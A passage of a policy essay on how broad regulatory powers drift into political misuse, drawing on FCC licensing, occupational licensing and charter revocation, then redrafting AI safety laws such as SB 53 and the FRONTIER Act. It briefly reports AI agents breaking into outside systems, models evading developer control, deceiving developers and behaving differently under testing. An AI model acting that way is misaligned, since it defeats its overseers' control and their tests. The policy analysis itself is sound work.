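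The FCC has often declined to use its power. In 1998 it rejected petitions against the licenses of four Denver television stations over violence in their news programs. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC recognizes 'widest latitude' for independence of news* (1998), the FCC said stations should have the "widest latitude of journalistic discretion". TV Technology's *FCC rejects call for denial of 18 Chicago TV station licenses* reports that the FCC also refused to hold up 18 license renewals after a progressive newspaper accused the stations of neglecting news and children's programs, finding that the newspaper had not supported its claims. Two cases don't show how often the FCC declines to act, but they are consistent with Stuart Benjamin's count of only a handful of refusals and revocations in 25 years.

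Refusals are also rare in the legal profession, at 1 percent of applicants or less in the states with known figures. In Florida, 8,691 people applied for barber licenses between 2011 and 2015, and the state disqualified 18 of them over their criminal history. Eight of the 18 asked for a review and won.

The 18 applicants Florida initially rejected were about 0.2 percent of all applicants, but most applicants presumably had no record. If 6 percent had one, as in Texas, Florida had about 520 applicants with records and initially rejected about 3.5 percent of them. Texas, one of the few states that kept count, approved 69 percent of barber applicants with records in 2014 and 79 percent in 2015. Officials in several other states estimated approval rates of 90 percent or more, and the much lower Texas rates suggest that some of those estimates were too high.

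Charter revocation is rare too, but nobody seems to have counted the cases nationally. In *How Occupational Licensing Laws Harm Public Safety and the Formerly Incarcerated*, a paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Haggerty (2018) found that data on licensing boards' decisions were "virtually nonexistent". Haggerty proposed that states unwilling to change their laws should at least publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

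Refusal rates also leave out people who give up. A North Carolina official told Ewald that denials were rare among barbers who completed the review but that "a significant number drop out". The FCC's *Broadcast radio and television*, a chapter in a report on local news, quotes the newscaster Dan Rather on his early job at a Houston radio station owned by a newspaper. He recalled that the newspaper's reporters did not worry about the FCC, but the station's staff discussed how the FCC might react to a story. Political use can also do a lot of damage even when it is very rare, because someone who wants to intimidate an industry needs to punish only a few of its members.

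### Lists, proof of harm and lighter penalties

With **listed offenses**, people know in advance what will count against them. Florida's barber board lists about 80 offenses, including burglary and possession of an alligator, that do not disqualify an applicant. Staff can approve people with those convictions without asking the board. Delaware lists about 32 offenses that require a closer look. Officials in half a dozen states told Ewald that such limits partly explained why they approved so many people.

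But a list can also be harsh. Haggerty cites a count of about 27,000 state licensing restrictions on people with records. More than 12,000 of them applied to any felony, and more than 11,000 gave the board no choice. A rule that no felon may cut hair is clear, but it is worse for most applicants than a vague standard applied by a tolerant board.

**Requiring proof of harm** did little good when the accuser could presume the harm. New York's court required a threat to the public in the sugar case, but by 1927 Pennsylvania's judges saw little need for one. The requirement worked better in North Carolina, where the FTC examined the evidence on teeth whitening and rejected the dentists' safety claims.

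Waiting for an injury would sometimes delay action too long, however, as when John Brinkley diagnosed illnesses by radio. It is more sensible to require evidence that harm is likely, as long as someone other than the accuser judges the evidence.

**Graduated penalties** let a judge stop misconduct without destroying a business. A judge found that Donald Trump's New York companies had committed fraud but declined in 2024 to dissolve them because, according to H2O, there was little risk of future fraud.

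But lighter penalties also make it easier to punish minor conduct. The FCC would have had trouble justifying closing a station over one swear word, but it could threaten a fine. Small fines may also fail to deter rich offenders, as the margarine company showed. Graduated penalties therefore do more to limit the damage from a bad decision than to prevent bad decisions.

### Judges, reasons and free speech

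**A separate judge** helped most against political use. The NAACP, ABC and Anthropic all won rulings after officials had openly stated their motives or treated similar organizations differently. Judges helped much less when they shared the officials' moral views. Pennsylvania's highest court extended the charter power to Sunday baseball, and a federal court approved the closure of Robert Shuler's station partly because he had offended religious listeners.

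Judges are also too slow to spare a target the cost of a long case, as the NAACP and the Texas shelter found.

**Published reasons** give judges and the public something to check. Maine requires a licensing agency to state in writing why it refused someone over a conviction. Texas publishes guidelines that explain how each type of crime relates to each occupation. When the Pentagon had to defend its four-page memo on Anthropic, Judge Rita Lin could compare the memo's claims with the evidence.

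But officials can give written reasons and still act unfairly. The radio commission explained at length why it preferred "well-rounded" stations. The FCC cited employment discrimination, a respectable reason, when it told ABC why it was conducting a review, but a judge found that the review was probably retaliation. Written reasons are most useful when someone can demand the evidence behind them.

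**Judicial review after *Loper Bright*** is less deferential to federal agencies, but it may help least with the broadest mandates. The Supreme Court recognized in that decision that Congress sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" to give an agency discretion. Judges then only enforce the limits of that discretion and check that the agency has reasoned properly.

"Public interest" is probably such a phrase. Judges can also read a term broadly themselves, as the appeals court in Washington did with "manipulate" in Anthropic's case. *Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts review state attorneys general or licensing boards.

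**Free speech limits on informal coercion** cover threats that never become orders. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about insurers' violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten private companies with regulation to make them punish its speech.

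The principle seems to fit Brendan Carr's warning about Jimmy Kimmel well. It also lets the target of the pressure sue even if the company that was threatened gives in. This is useful because insurers and networks want to stay on good terms with their regulators. But the target has to prove there was a threat, which is harder when a careful official hints at it rather than stating it. Winning may not bring compensation either. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

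### Commissioners, outside members and expiry dates

**Independent commissioners** lost much of their legal protection on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that let Congress forbid presidents to fire FTC members without good cause, such as neglect of duty. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the majority regarded enforcing the law against private parties as executive power, which the president must be able to control by removing the officials who use it.

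The decision directly covers only the FTC, but it casts doubt on similar protections at dozens of other agencies. On the same day, the justices upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history.

The record of independent commissions is mixed. The FTC stopped the North Carolina dentists, but the bipartisan radio commission took Shuler off the air. The FCC's independence rested largely on custom, because its statute never expressly protected commissioners from dismissal, and Carr has said it is not independent. So *Slaughter* weakened a real safeguard, though it had not reliably prevented drift. The ruling also makes coalitional drift more likely, since a new president can replace commissioners at once.

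Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that on a commission where the president's party has a bare majority, a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the other side. Such a rule could also delay the commission's actions or block them entirely. Carr's podcast remark about Kimmel needed no vote, so the rule would not have prevented it.

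**Outside members on boards** might reduce capture, but the cases offer little evidence because few boards have given outsiders real power. A single outsider, like the consumer member of North Carolina's dental board, can easily end up with no real influence. A majority of outsiders would make self-dealing harder, though they would need expert advice on clinical questions.

**Expiry dates** force legislators to reconsider a power. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies, under which a licensing board closes unless legislators renew it after a review. Many states copied it, but the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found in 2015 that states had stopped licensing an occupation only eight times in about 40 years. Alabama let its barber board lapse in 1983 and began licensing barbers again 30 years later. Customers seldom have as strong a reason to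 attend the review as members of the licensed trade.

Mississippi's good-moral-character requirement for barbers expired in 2016, but a staff member told Ewald that the board had not rejected anyone over a conviction in many years. The expiry probably changed little, though it did remove a power that a stricter board could have used later.

A mandate that expires makes officials justify their power in a sunset review, whereas a license that expires after a few months puts the burden on the holder, who must justify staying in business.

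### A felony threshold for charters

State laws on charters are still broad. The Maine Legislature's *Grounds for judicial dissolution*, for example, lets the attorney general seek to dissolve a corporation that has "continued to exceed or abuse" its legal authority. Free Speech For People (2015), a group that campaigns against corporate power, proposed a model law that would also let citizens and shareholders sue, but only if they alleged three different corporate felonies within ten years.

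The threshold does not apply to the attorney general, so it would not have prevented the suits against the Athletics, the NAACP or the Texas shelter, all of which attorneys general brought. Private plaintiffs would also only have to allege the felonies, and as the Texas cases showed, an unproved allegation can be very expensive for the accused. Requiring convictions before anyone could sue, including the attorney general, would be a much better safeguard against political use.

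It would also miss some companies that deserve to close. In 1899 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the revocation of a medical college's charter because the college gave degrees to anyone who paid $25. According to H2O, the court did so without finding that the college had committed a crime.

Reclaim Democracy's *Draft language introduced in California* goes further toward a fixed rule. The proposed bill would bar a corporation that committed three "major violations" in ten years from incorporating or doing local business in the state. This would leave officials less room to favor a friendly company. But a large company has more employees who can break the law, and prosecutors, who would still decide what to charge, might avoid charging a third violation if it would close a major employer.

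### A list of the FCC's powers

The FCC could in principle do its technical work without a general power over programs. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech center at Columbia University, the lawyer Rachel Goodman proposes that Congress list the subjects the FCC may regulate and state that the agency has no other power over speech. She also proposes that Congress repeal the news distortion policy, which is not set out in any statute. Goodman's organization, Protect Democracy, represents former FCC officials who also want that policy repealed.

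Goodman would also strengthen the ban on censorship, which since Brinkley's case has done little to stop the FCC from punishing a station after a program airs. The proposed law would extend the ban to punishment through licensing and let broadcasters sue, and the FCC would have to show that it had acted lawfully.

The history of educational broadcasting gives some support for specific rules. Under the general standard, many college stations disappeared in the late 1920s. In 1952 the FCC reserved 242 television channels for educational use, and a later FCC report suggests that public broadcasting might never have developed without such reservations. A regulator can thus help a kind of programming by setting aside channels for it, without judging what each station says.

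The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Congress needs to curtail the FCC's public interest authority* recommends abolishing the public interest duty or, as a second choice, having Congress treat any station that uses its frequency as serving the public interest. The second option would end most political pressure through licenses, but it would also have let WLBT keep its license despite cutting off a program on race relations, because the station was using its frequency. Goodman's approach could deal with such a station if Congress put racial exclusion on the list of offenses, though few legislators would have thought of doing so in 1934.

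The FCC defended the broad duty in 2026 by pointing out that broadcasters, unlike newspapers and streaming services, need a government license. But the need for a license does not explain why its conditions have to be vague.

Both parties have found the existing power useful. In *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check*, Daniel Suhr defends his own complaints by pointing out that a dozen Democratic senators argued in 2018 that alleged news distortion affected Sinclair's fitness to hold licenses. His example also shows why each party should worry about leaving the power to the other.

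### Convictions instead of character

States have gone furthest in replacing "good moral character". *Recent Licensing Reforms for Workers with Criminal Records*, published by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that opposes many licensing rules, reports that 19 states generally bar licensing boards from using such vague standards against people with criminal records. Four more states and the District of Columbia have removed them from many licenses. Twenty states and the District prohibit boards from considering arrests that did not lead to a conviction, and 13 states limit the use of old convictions. The CSG Justice Center's *Fair Chance Licensing Solutions* reports that 35 states passed or significantly amended such laws between 2020 and 2025.

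Indiana's 2018 law is among the more complete. According to Haggerty, it requires agencies to list disqualifying crimes, allows a refusal only if the crime relates directly to the job, and limits the use of crimes more than five years old that were neither violent nor sexual. In 21 states and the District, people can ask a board whether their record would disqualify them before they pay for training. This helps applicants who would otherwise give up because they cannot predict the answer.

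The best available measurement comes from Illinois. A 2017 law stopped many of the state's licensing boards from relying on good character or on arrests without convictions, and let them refuse someone over a conviction only if it related directly to the work. Darwyyn Deyo and Alicia Plemmons found in *Free to work* (2025) that after the law, employment grew more in generally licensed industries than in unlicensed work, and crime fell. Sigaud adds in *Illinois licensing reform has improved employment, reduced crime* that property crime fell most in Cook County, which includes Chicago. That article comes from a research center where Deyo also works.

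These results are encouraging, especially because crime did not rise. But they come from one state, and comparing industries does not show whether people with records got the new jobs. The law also changed several things at once, so the results do not isolate the effect of dropping the character test.

The Institute for Justice's *Barred from Working* (2020) cites an older Arizona State University report, which found that reoffending rose by an average of 9 percent in states with heavy licensing and fell by 2.5 percent in states with light licensing and no character requirements. This comparison has a similar weakness, because states differ in many other ways that affect crime. The Arizona State report itself found that the general job market mattered more than licensing.

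Studies of related reforms are less encouraging. The economists Agan and Garin found that clearing an existing criminal record did not improve employment on average, though it did increase gig work through online platforms. "Ban-the-box" laws remove the question about convictions from job applications. *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) describes one study of these laws that found no significant effect on people released from prison in King County, Washington, and another that found lower employment and earnings in Massachusetts.

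The Illinois law may work better than these reforms because it changes who can get a license, while they changed only what employers could see. But a license does not guarantee a job. The economists Blair and Chung found that licensing narrowed the racial wage gap where employers could not easily learn about criminal records, apparently because employers took a license that excluded people with records as evidence that its holder had none. Relaxing the exclusion may therefore help applicants with records but make the license less useful to Black workers without them.

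### What narrower rules miss

Boards can sometimes get around a narrow rule. Ewald found that many jurisdictions judge applicants by their "conduct" rather than their convictions, so a police officer's allegation can count even if no court confirmed it. A law that limits the use of convictions but leaves "unprofessional conduct" undefined may change only the words officials cite. Companies can get around narrow rules too. If a law closed corporations after three felonies, owners could divide risky work among several subsidiaries.

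A list also cannot include a harm that nobody has thought of. If teeth whitening had turned out to burn people's gums, a North Carolina board limited to listed practices would have had to wait for the legislature. The dental board could have taken a middle course by proposing a formal rule, but it never did. A rule would have taken longer than sending letters, but the dentists would have had to show their evidence to someone who did not sell teeth whitening.

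## How AI safety laws could drift and how to draft against it

The main AI safety laws and bills differ widely in how much they rely on general phrases rather than listing the dangers they cover.

### The words of the laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is among the narrowest AI safety laws. Its text, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that train such models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and report critical safety incidents to the state.

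A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
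- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" prevent an official from adding up unconnected injuries. A popular model has hundreds of millions of users, so an official who could add them up would reach 50 for almost any complaint. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an early federal draft left those words out. The bill that followed put them back.

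SB 53 gives California no power to block a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, hides an incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". Its concern is that enforcement will be weak, but suspicion is also a poor way to choose which developers to sue. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the attorney general treats developers alike.

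A narrow statute also does not limit the broader laws around it. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents probably did not meet the injury test. California still sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, which SB 53 leaves in force.

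New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

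But New York gave its officials more power than California did. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules as well as enforce them. Maria Vullo headed that department during the dispute over insurers and gun groups. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the attorney general will also enforce some of the duties. The definitions may be narrow, but the office will decide through its rules how much a developer has to do to comply.

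The European Union's AI Act is much broader. It regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

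The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, requires its signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The list is open-ended because signatories must also search for other systemic risks, and the code cannot narrow the AI Act itself.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, openly regulate opinion. Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or is obscene. Political control was one of the measures' purposes from the start, so using them against political jokes would not be drift.

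### The American proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It borrows most of California's definition of catastrophic risk and adds cyber weapons. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

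The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either very precisely, so this is an open-ended mandate inside an otherwise specific bill. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved fail this test, unless the verifier had warned of the fault and the developer ignored the warning. The licensing rules require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but a verifier that fears losing its license has a reason to guess which conclusions the under secretary wants.

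The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the safeguards on this power are unusually good. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary has to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one. However, the bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a chance of future harm, and that chance can be present today even if the harm is years away. Read literally, the definition removes most of the urgency that "imminent" seems to require.

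| Law or bill | Trigger | Who decides | Who has to prove what | Main sanction | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Broken duties about listed catastrophic risks | The attorney general sues and a judge rules | The state proves a violation, as in any civil suit | Up to $1 million per violation | State courts |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same | A state financial regulator and the attorney general | The state, by the usual rule | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | State courts |
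| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk" | The European Commission | The developer rebuts the presumption, and the Commission justifies its orders | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall | The EU's Court of Justice |
| China's interim measures | Banned content | The internet regulator and other ministries | Providers that can sway public opinion undergo a security assessment | Warnings, suspension and penalties under other laws | Administrative appeal or a lawsuit |
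| FRONTIER Act, July version | Listed catastrophic risks, if "present or impending" | The commerce secretary | The secretary justifies the order | Suspension, and up to $10 million a day for defying it | Federal courts in Washington |

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other bills have joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

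Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing systems usually make applicants prove that they qualify, as radio stations and would-be lawyers had to. If the MONITOR Act does the same, the government could block a model's release without showing that the model is dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.

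*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Those phrases would not restrain a determined official unless the final text ties them to specific harms and requires the government to prove the danger.

### Three test complaints

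Suppose a regulator receives complaints about three AI models. One has helped a user build a dangerous pathogen, another writes explicit sexual fiction for adults who ask for it, and the third mocks the head of government.

| Law or bill | Pathogen | Sexual fiction | Mockery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered, but mainly through duties to plan and report | Not covered | Not covered |
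| EU AI Act | Covered, and the Commission can restrict the model | Arguable under the act, but not one of the code's four risks | Arguable only as part of large-scale manipulation |
| China's interim measures | Covered as a danger to national security | Banned if officials find it obscene | Probably banned |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Covered, and the secretary can suspend the model | Not covered | Not covered |
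| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Within their purpose | Depends on the standards officials set | Depends on the standards, within the limits of the First Amendment |

A narrowly worded law can miss dangers like the pathogen. If nobody has been hurt yet, California's law may not even require a report. The developer would have broken the law by lying about the risk or ignoring its own framework, but if it wrote a weak framework and followed it, it might have done nothing illegal.

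A European official who disliked the sexual fiction could claim that it harmed public health or society as a whole. The case would be weak because the risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler ones can write erotica. Mockery would be even harder to punish because European law protects free expression. But a developer might still drop such content to avoid a legal challenge.

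None of the American texts in force lets an official cite the mockery as a reason. An official who was angry about it could still look for another violation, as the FCC turned to ABC's hiring practices after a joke about the president's wife. Developers' safety frameworks contain many promises, and a hostile investigator may well find a broken one. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, that could cost up to $1 million per day, so a breach that went unnoticed for a year could bring a penalty of $365 million. The threat of such a penalty would give officials a lot of leverage over a company whose model had offended them.

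### Dean Ball's argument

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, argued in 2024 that a regulator of AI models would end up policing ordinary uses of AI even if its founders meant to prevent only catastrophes. His example in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The version Ball discussed would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' safety certifications.

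Ball assumed that AI would threaten the incomes of well-connected groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to political pressure. He then imagined the division's staff with little to do, because the FBI and the attorney general would take over if AI caused a real disaster. Without a disaster, the staff would need some other way to prove their worth.

Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask their allies in the legislature for help. The division has no authority over education, but it holds documents in which developers gave reasonable assurance that their models were safe. Under pressure from legislators, the staff reread the documents and decide that the assurances fall short. They send the developers a stern letter, then perhaps issue a subpoena or sue. The legislature rewards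 the division with more staff and wider powers.

Each step is believable, and the story resembles the North Carolina dental board's campaign against teeth whiteners. But it depends on details of SB 1047, under which the division could change the computing threshold for modified versions of large models at any time and reinterpret words such as "reasonable." Under SB 53, by contrast, officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the thresholds, which would release companies from the law, but not lower them to bring in smaller ones. A teachers' union would also struggle to argue that homeschooling risks 50 deaths in a single incident.

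The idle regulator Ball describes seems less likely after a year in which several companies' models broke into outside systems. His wider fear, that officials would use power over models for other purposes, looks better founded, because the Pentagon did something similar to Anthropic. But the Pentagon used a procurement law when no model regulator existed, so declining to create one does not remove the danger.

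A reader commenting on Ball's article made another good reply. If a scandal breaks and no agency exists, the reader argued, politicians will pass a law during a moral panic, and it will probably be broader and worse than a minimal law passed in advance. But a panic can also widen an existing minimal law. The reader's first choice was a set of federal principles to prevent such abuse.

### Capture from both sides

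Some critics of AI regulation say that safety rules protect the largest companies. Suppose that audits, security and reporting cost $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models. A market leader asking for a license requirement fits Stigler's theory that established firms seek regulation to keep out competitors.

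The usual reply is that the current laws exempt small companies from the expensive duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires continuous outside verification only of developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Such a rule raises costs for the leading developers but not for their smaller rivals. The objection is stronger against the MONITOR Act, because a newcomer with a covered model would earn nothing from the model until the government approved it.

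Many supporters of regulation fear the opposite, that companies talk about safety to get a weak law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. He thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, and that the bill could prevent stronger rules later.

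If he is right, this is an attempt at what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A weak federal law does the most damage when it also overrides state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the early federal draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best framework proposed up to that point, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

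Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from outside. After the export controls on Fable and Mythos, it had an honest reason to want limits on federal orders, but those limits would also help its business. It is more useful to judge each clause by its effects. Requiring the government to show evidence before a shutdown protects every developer, including those that officials dislike. If a clause blocks state regulation and puts nothing in its place, it mainly benefits the industry.

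Payment is another route to capture. New York will fund its new office with fees from developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This is a fairly small worry because a company can't use compulsory fees to reward a lenient office. Private auditors are a bigger worry because they may want the developer to hire them again. The July bill bars auditors and large developers from having a financial interest in each other and requires yearly reports to Congress on whether verifiers are independent. But it lets the developer choose and pay its auditor.

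### The case for broad powers

The strongest reason for general wording is that nobody can list all the dangers yet. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements of the FRONTIER Act from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification. He argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. Freedman has a stake in verification, but his point holds for lists of dangers.

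A gap appeared in California's list when it was little more than a year old. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency called in December 2026 for immediate upgrades to cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 does not clearly cover a model that helps a person break encryption, because the item on weapons leaves out cyber weapons and the item on cyberattacks covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The list also omits AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI, which the SAFE AI Act tries to control.

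The government could still act if Congress refused to pass a broad law. While Congress debated, the White House's task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A somewhat loosely worded statute that provides for hearings and judicial review may be safer than improvised orders that provide for neither.

These are good reasons to let officials stop a model quickly while they investigate a danger nobody predicted, but weaker reasons to let them keep it off the market for years without naming the danger.

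### Redrafting a clause

A legislature might begin with a clause like this:

> The Secretary may prohibit the development or release of any AI model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

On its words alone, a secretary could use it against all three test models, because people find disease, indecency and disrespect unacceptable. The first revision lists the harms, using the definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act:

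> The Secretary may prohibit the development or release of a frontier model that poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that the model will contribute substantially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage by (a) giving help that is not publicly available in making a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; (b) committing a violent crime, theft or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; or (c) escaping its developer's control.

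The clause no longer covers the sexual fiction or the mockery. It also doesn't cover a model that helps someone kill 40 people, or one that slightly harms each of ten million users. Other laws can deal with some of those harms, but the secretary could not block either model.

The next revision says what the secretary has to prove:

> The Secretary must show that the model more likely than not has the dangerous ability and that its safeguards do not reliably prevent use of that ability. The Secretary must give the developer the evidence in writing and explain why any model with similar abilities has not received the same order.

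The secretary must prove what the model can do, because proving that a disaster would happen would be far too hard. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, but a secretary who had to show that the epidemic would probably happen could not act. Experts can test whether a model can give the dangerous help, and a judge can review their findings.

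The duty to explain unequal treatment would have helped Anthropic in the dispute over Fable. But under this revision, some dangerous models will stay available. Tests can miss an ability, particularly if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and some evidence will come from intelligence sources that the government does not want to reveal. A closed hearing would help protect those sources, but it would not make the tests more reliable.

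A content exclusion comes next:

> The Secretary may not issue an order because a model's output is political, religious, sexual or offensive, or because of the developer's opinions or associations, even if the Secretary gives another reason. This rule does not protect output that gives technical help in causing a listed harm.

The list of harms already prevents the secretary from citing jokes as a reason to block a model. This revision lets a judge check whether the stated reason hides another one. It also lets nearly any developer whose executives have criticized the government claim retaliation, and some of those claims will delay justified orders. The exclusion also gives up most control over mass persuasion. If a model's answers led millions of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, the secretary could not block the model for its opinions. The EU's code treats large-scale manipulation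 as a systemic risk, and a legislature that agreed would need a separate law with its own safeguards.

So far the clause is slow. An emergency power fixes that, with a time limit:

> If waiting would probably allow a listed harm, the Secretary may restrict the model at once, but no more than necessary, for up to 45 days. On request, a judge must hear the developer within 14 days. The Secretary may extend the order once, for 90 days, on new evidence. Federal officials may not use any other law to restrict a model because of these risks.

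The 45- and 90-day periods come from the FRONTIER Act, but that bill lets the secretary renew a final order repeatedly on fresh findings. Under the draft here, the emergency ends after at most 135 days, and the secretary then has to meet the ordinary burden of proof. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is stricter in one way, because its emergency power begins only after a "covered incident has occurred". Waiting for an incident would prevent many false alarms, but it could be too late if the threat is a pathogen. The act also requires an order to be proportionate, which is worth keeping because the government might be able to disable one ability or exclude some users and leave the model running for everyone else.

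If the danger is real but the government cannot prove it in 135 days, the model becomes available again. Even a short order can do lasting damage to a company if its customers move to a competitor, and no order can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The ban on using other laws, which is similar to one in the FRONTIER Act, would stop officials from avoiding the hearing by sending an export control letter. But it would also take away a tool that is sometimes faster and more discreet, and officials might get around the ban by describing their concern as foreign access to technology.

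The last revision adds an expiry date and a way to update the list:

> This section expires after five years. Until then, the Secretary may add a harm to the list by published rule. Each addition lapses after one year unless Congress adopts it.

The temporary additions restore some of the flexibility lost by using a list, because a secretary could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. The secretary could misuse an addition for only a year, and the content exclusion would still apply. But the secretary could reissue the same rule when it lapsed, so the clause should also forbid that.

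Trades usually want their licensing boards renewed, but AI developers might prefer to see this power expire, and they would only have to persuade Congress to do nothing. A year may also be too short for Congress to adopt an addition. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praised the FRONTIER Act's sponsors for getting from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks, but more than four months later neither chamber had passed it.
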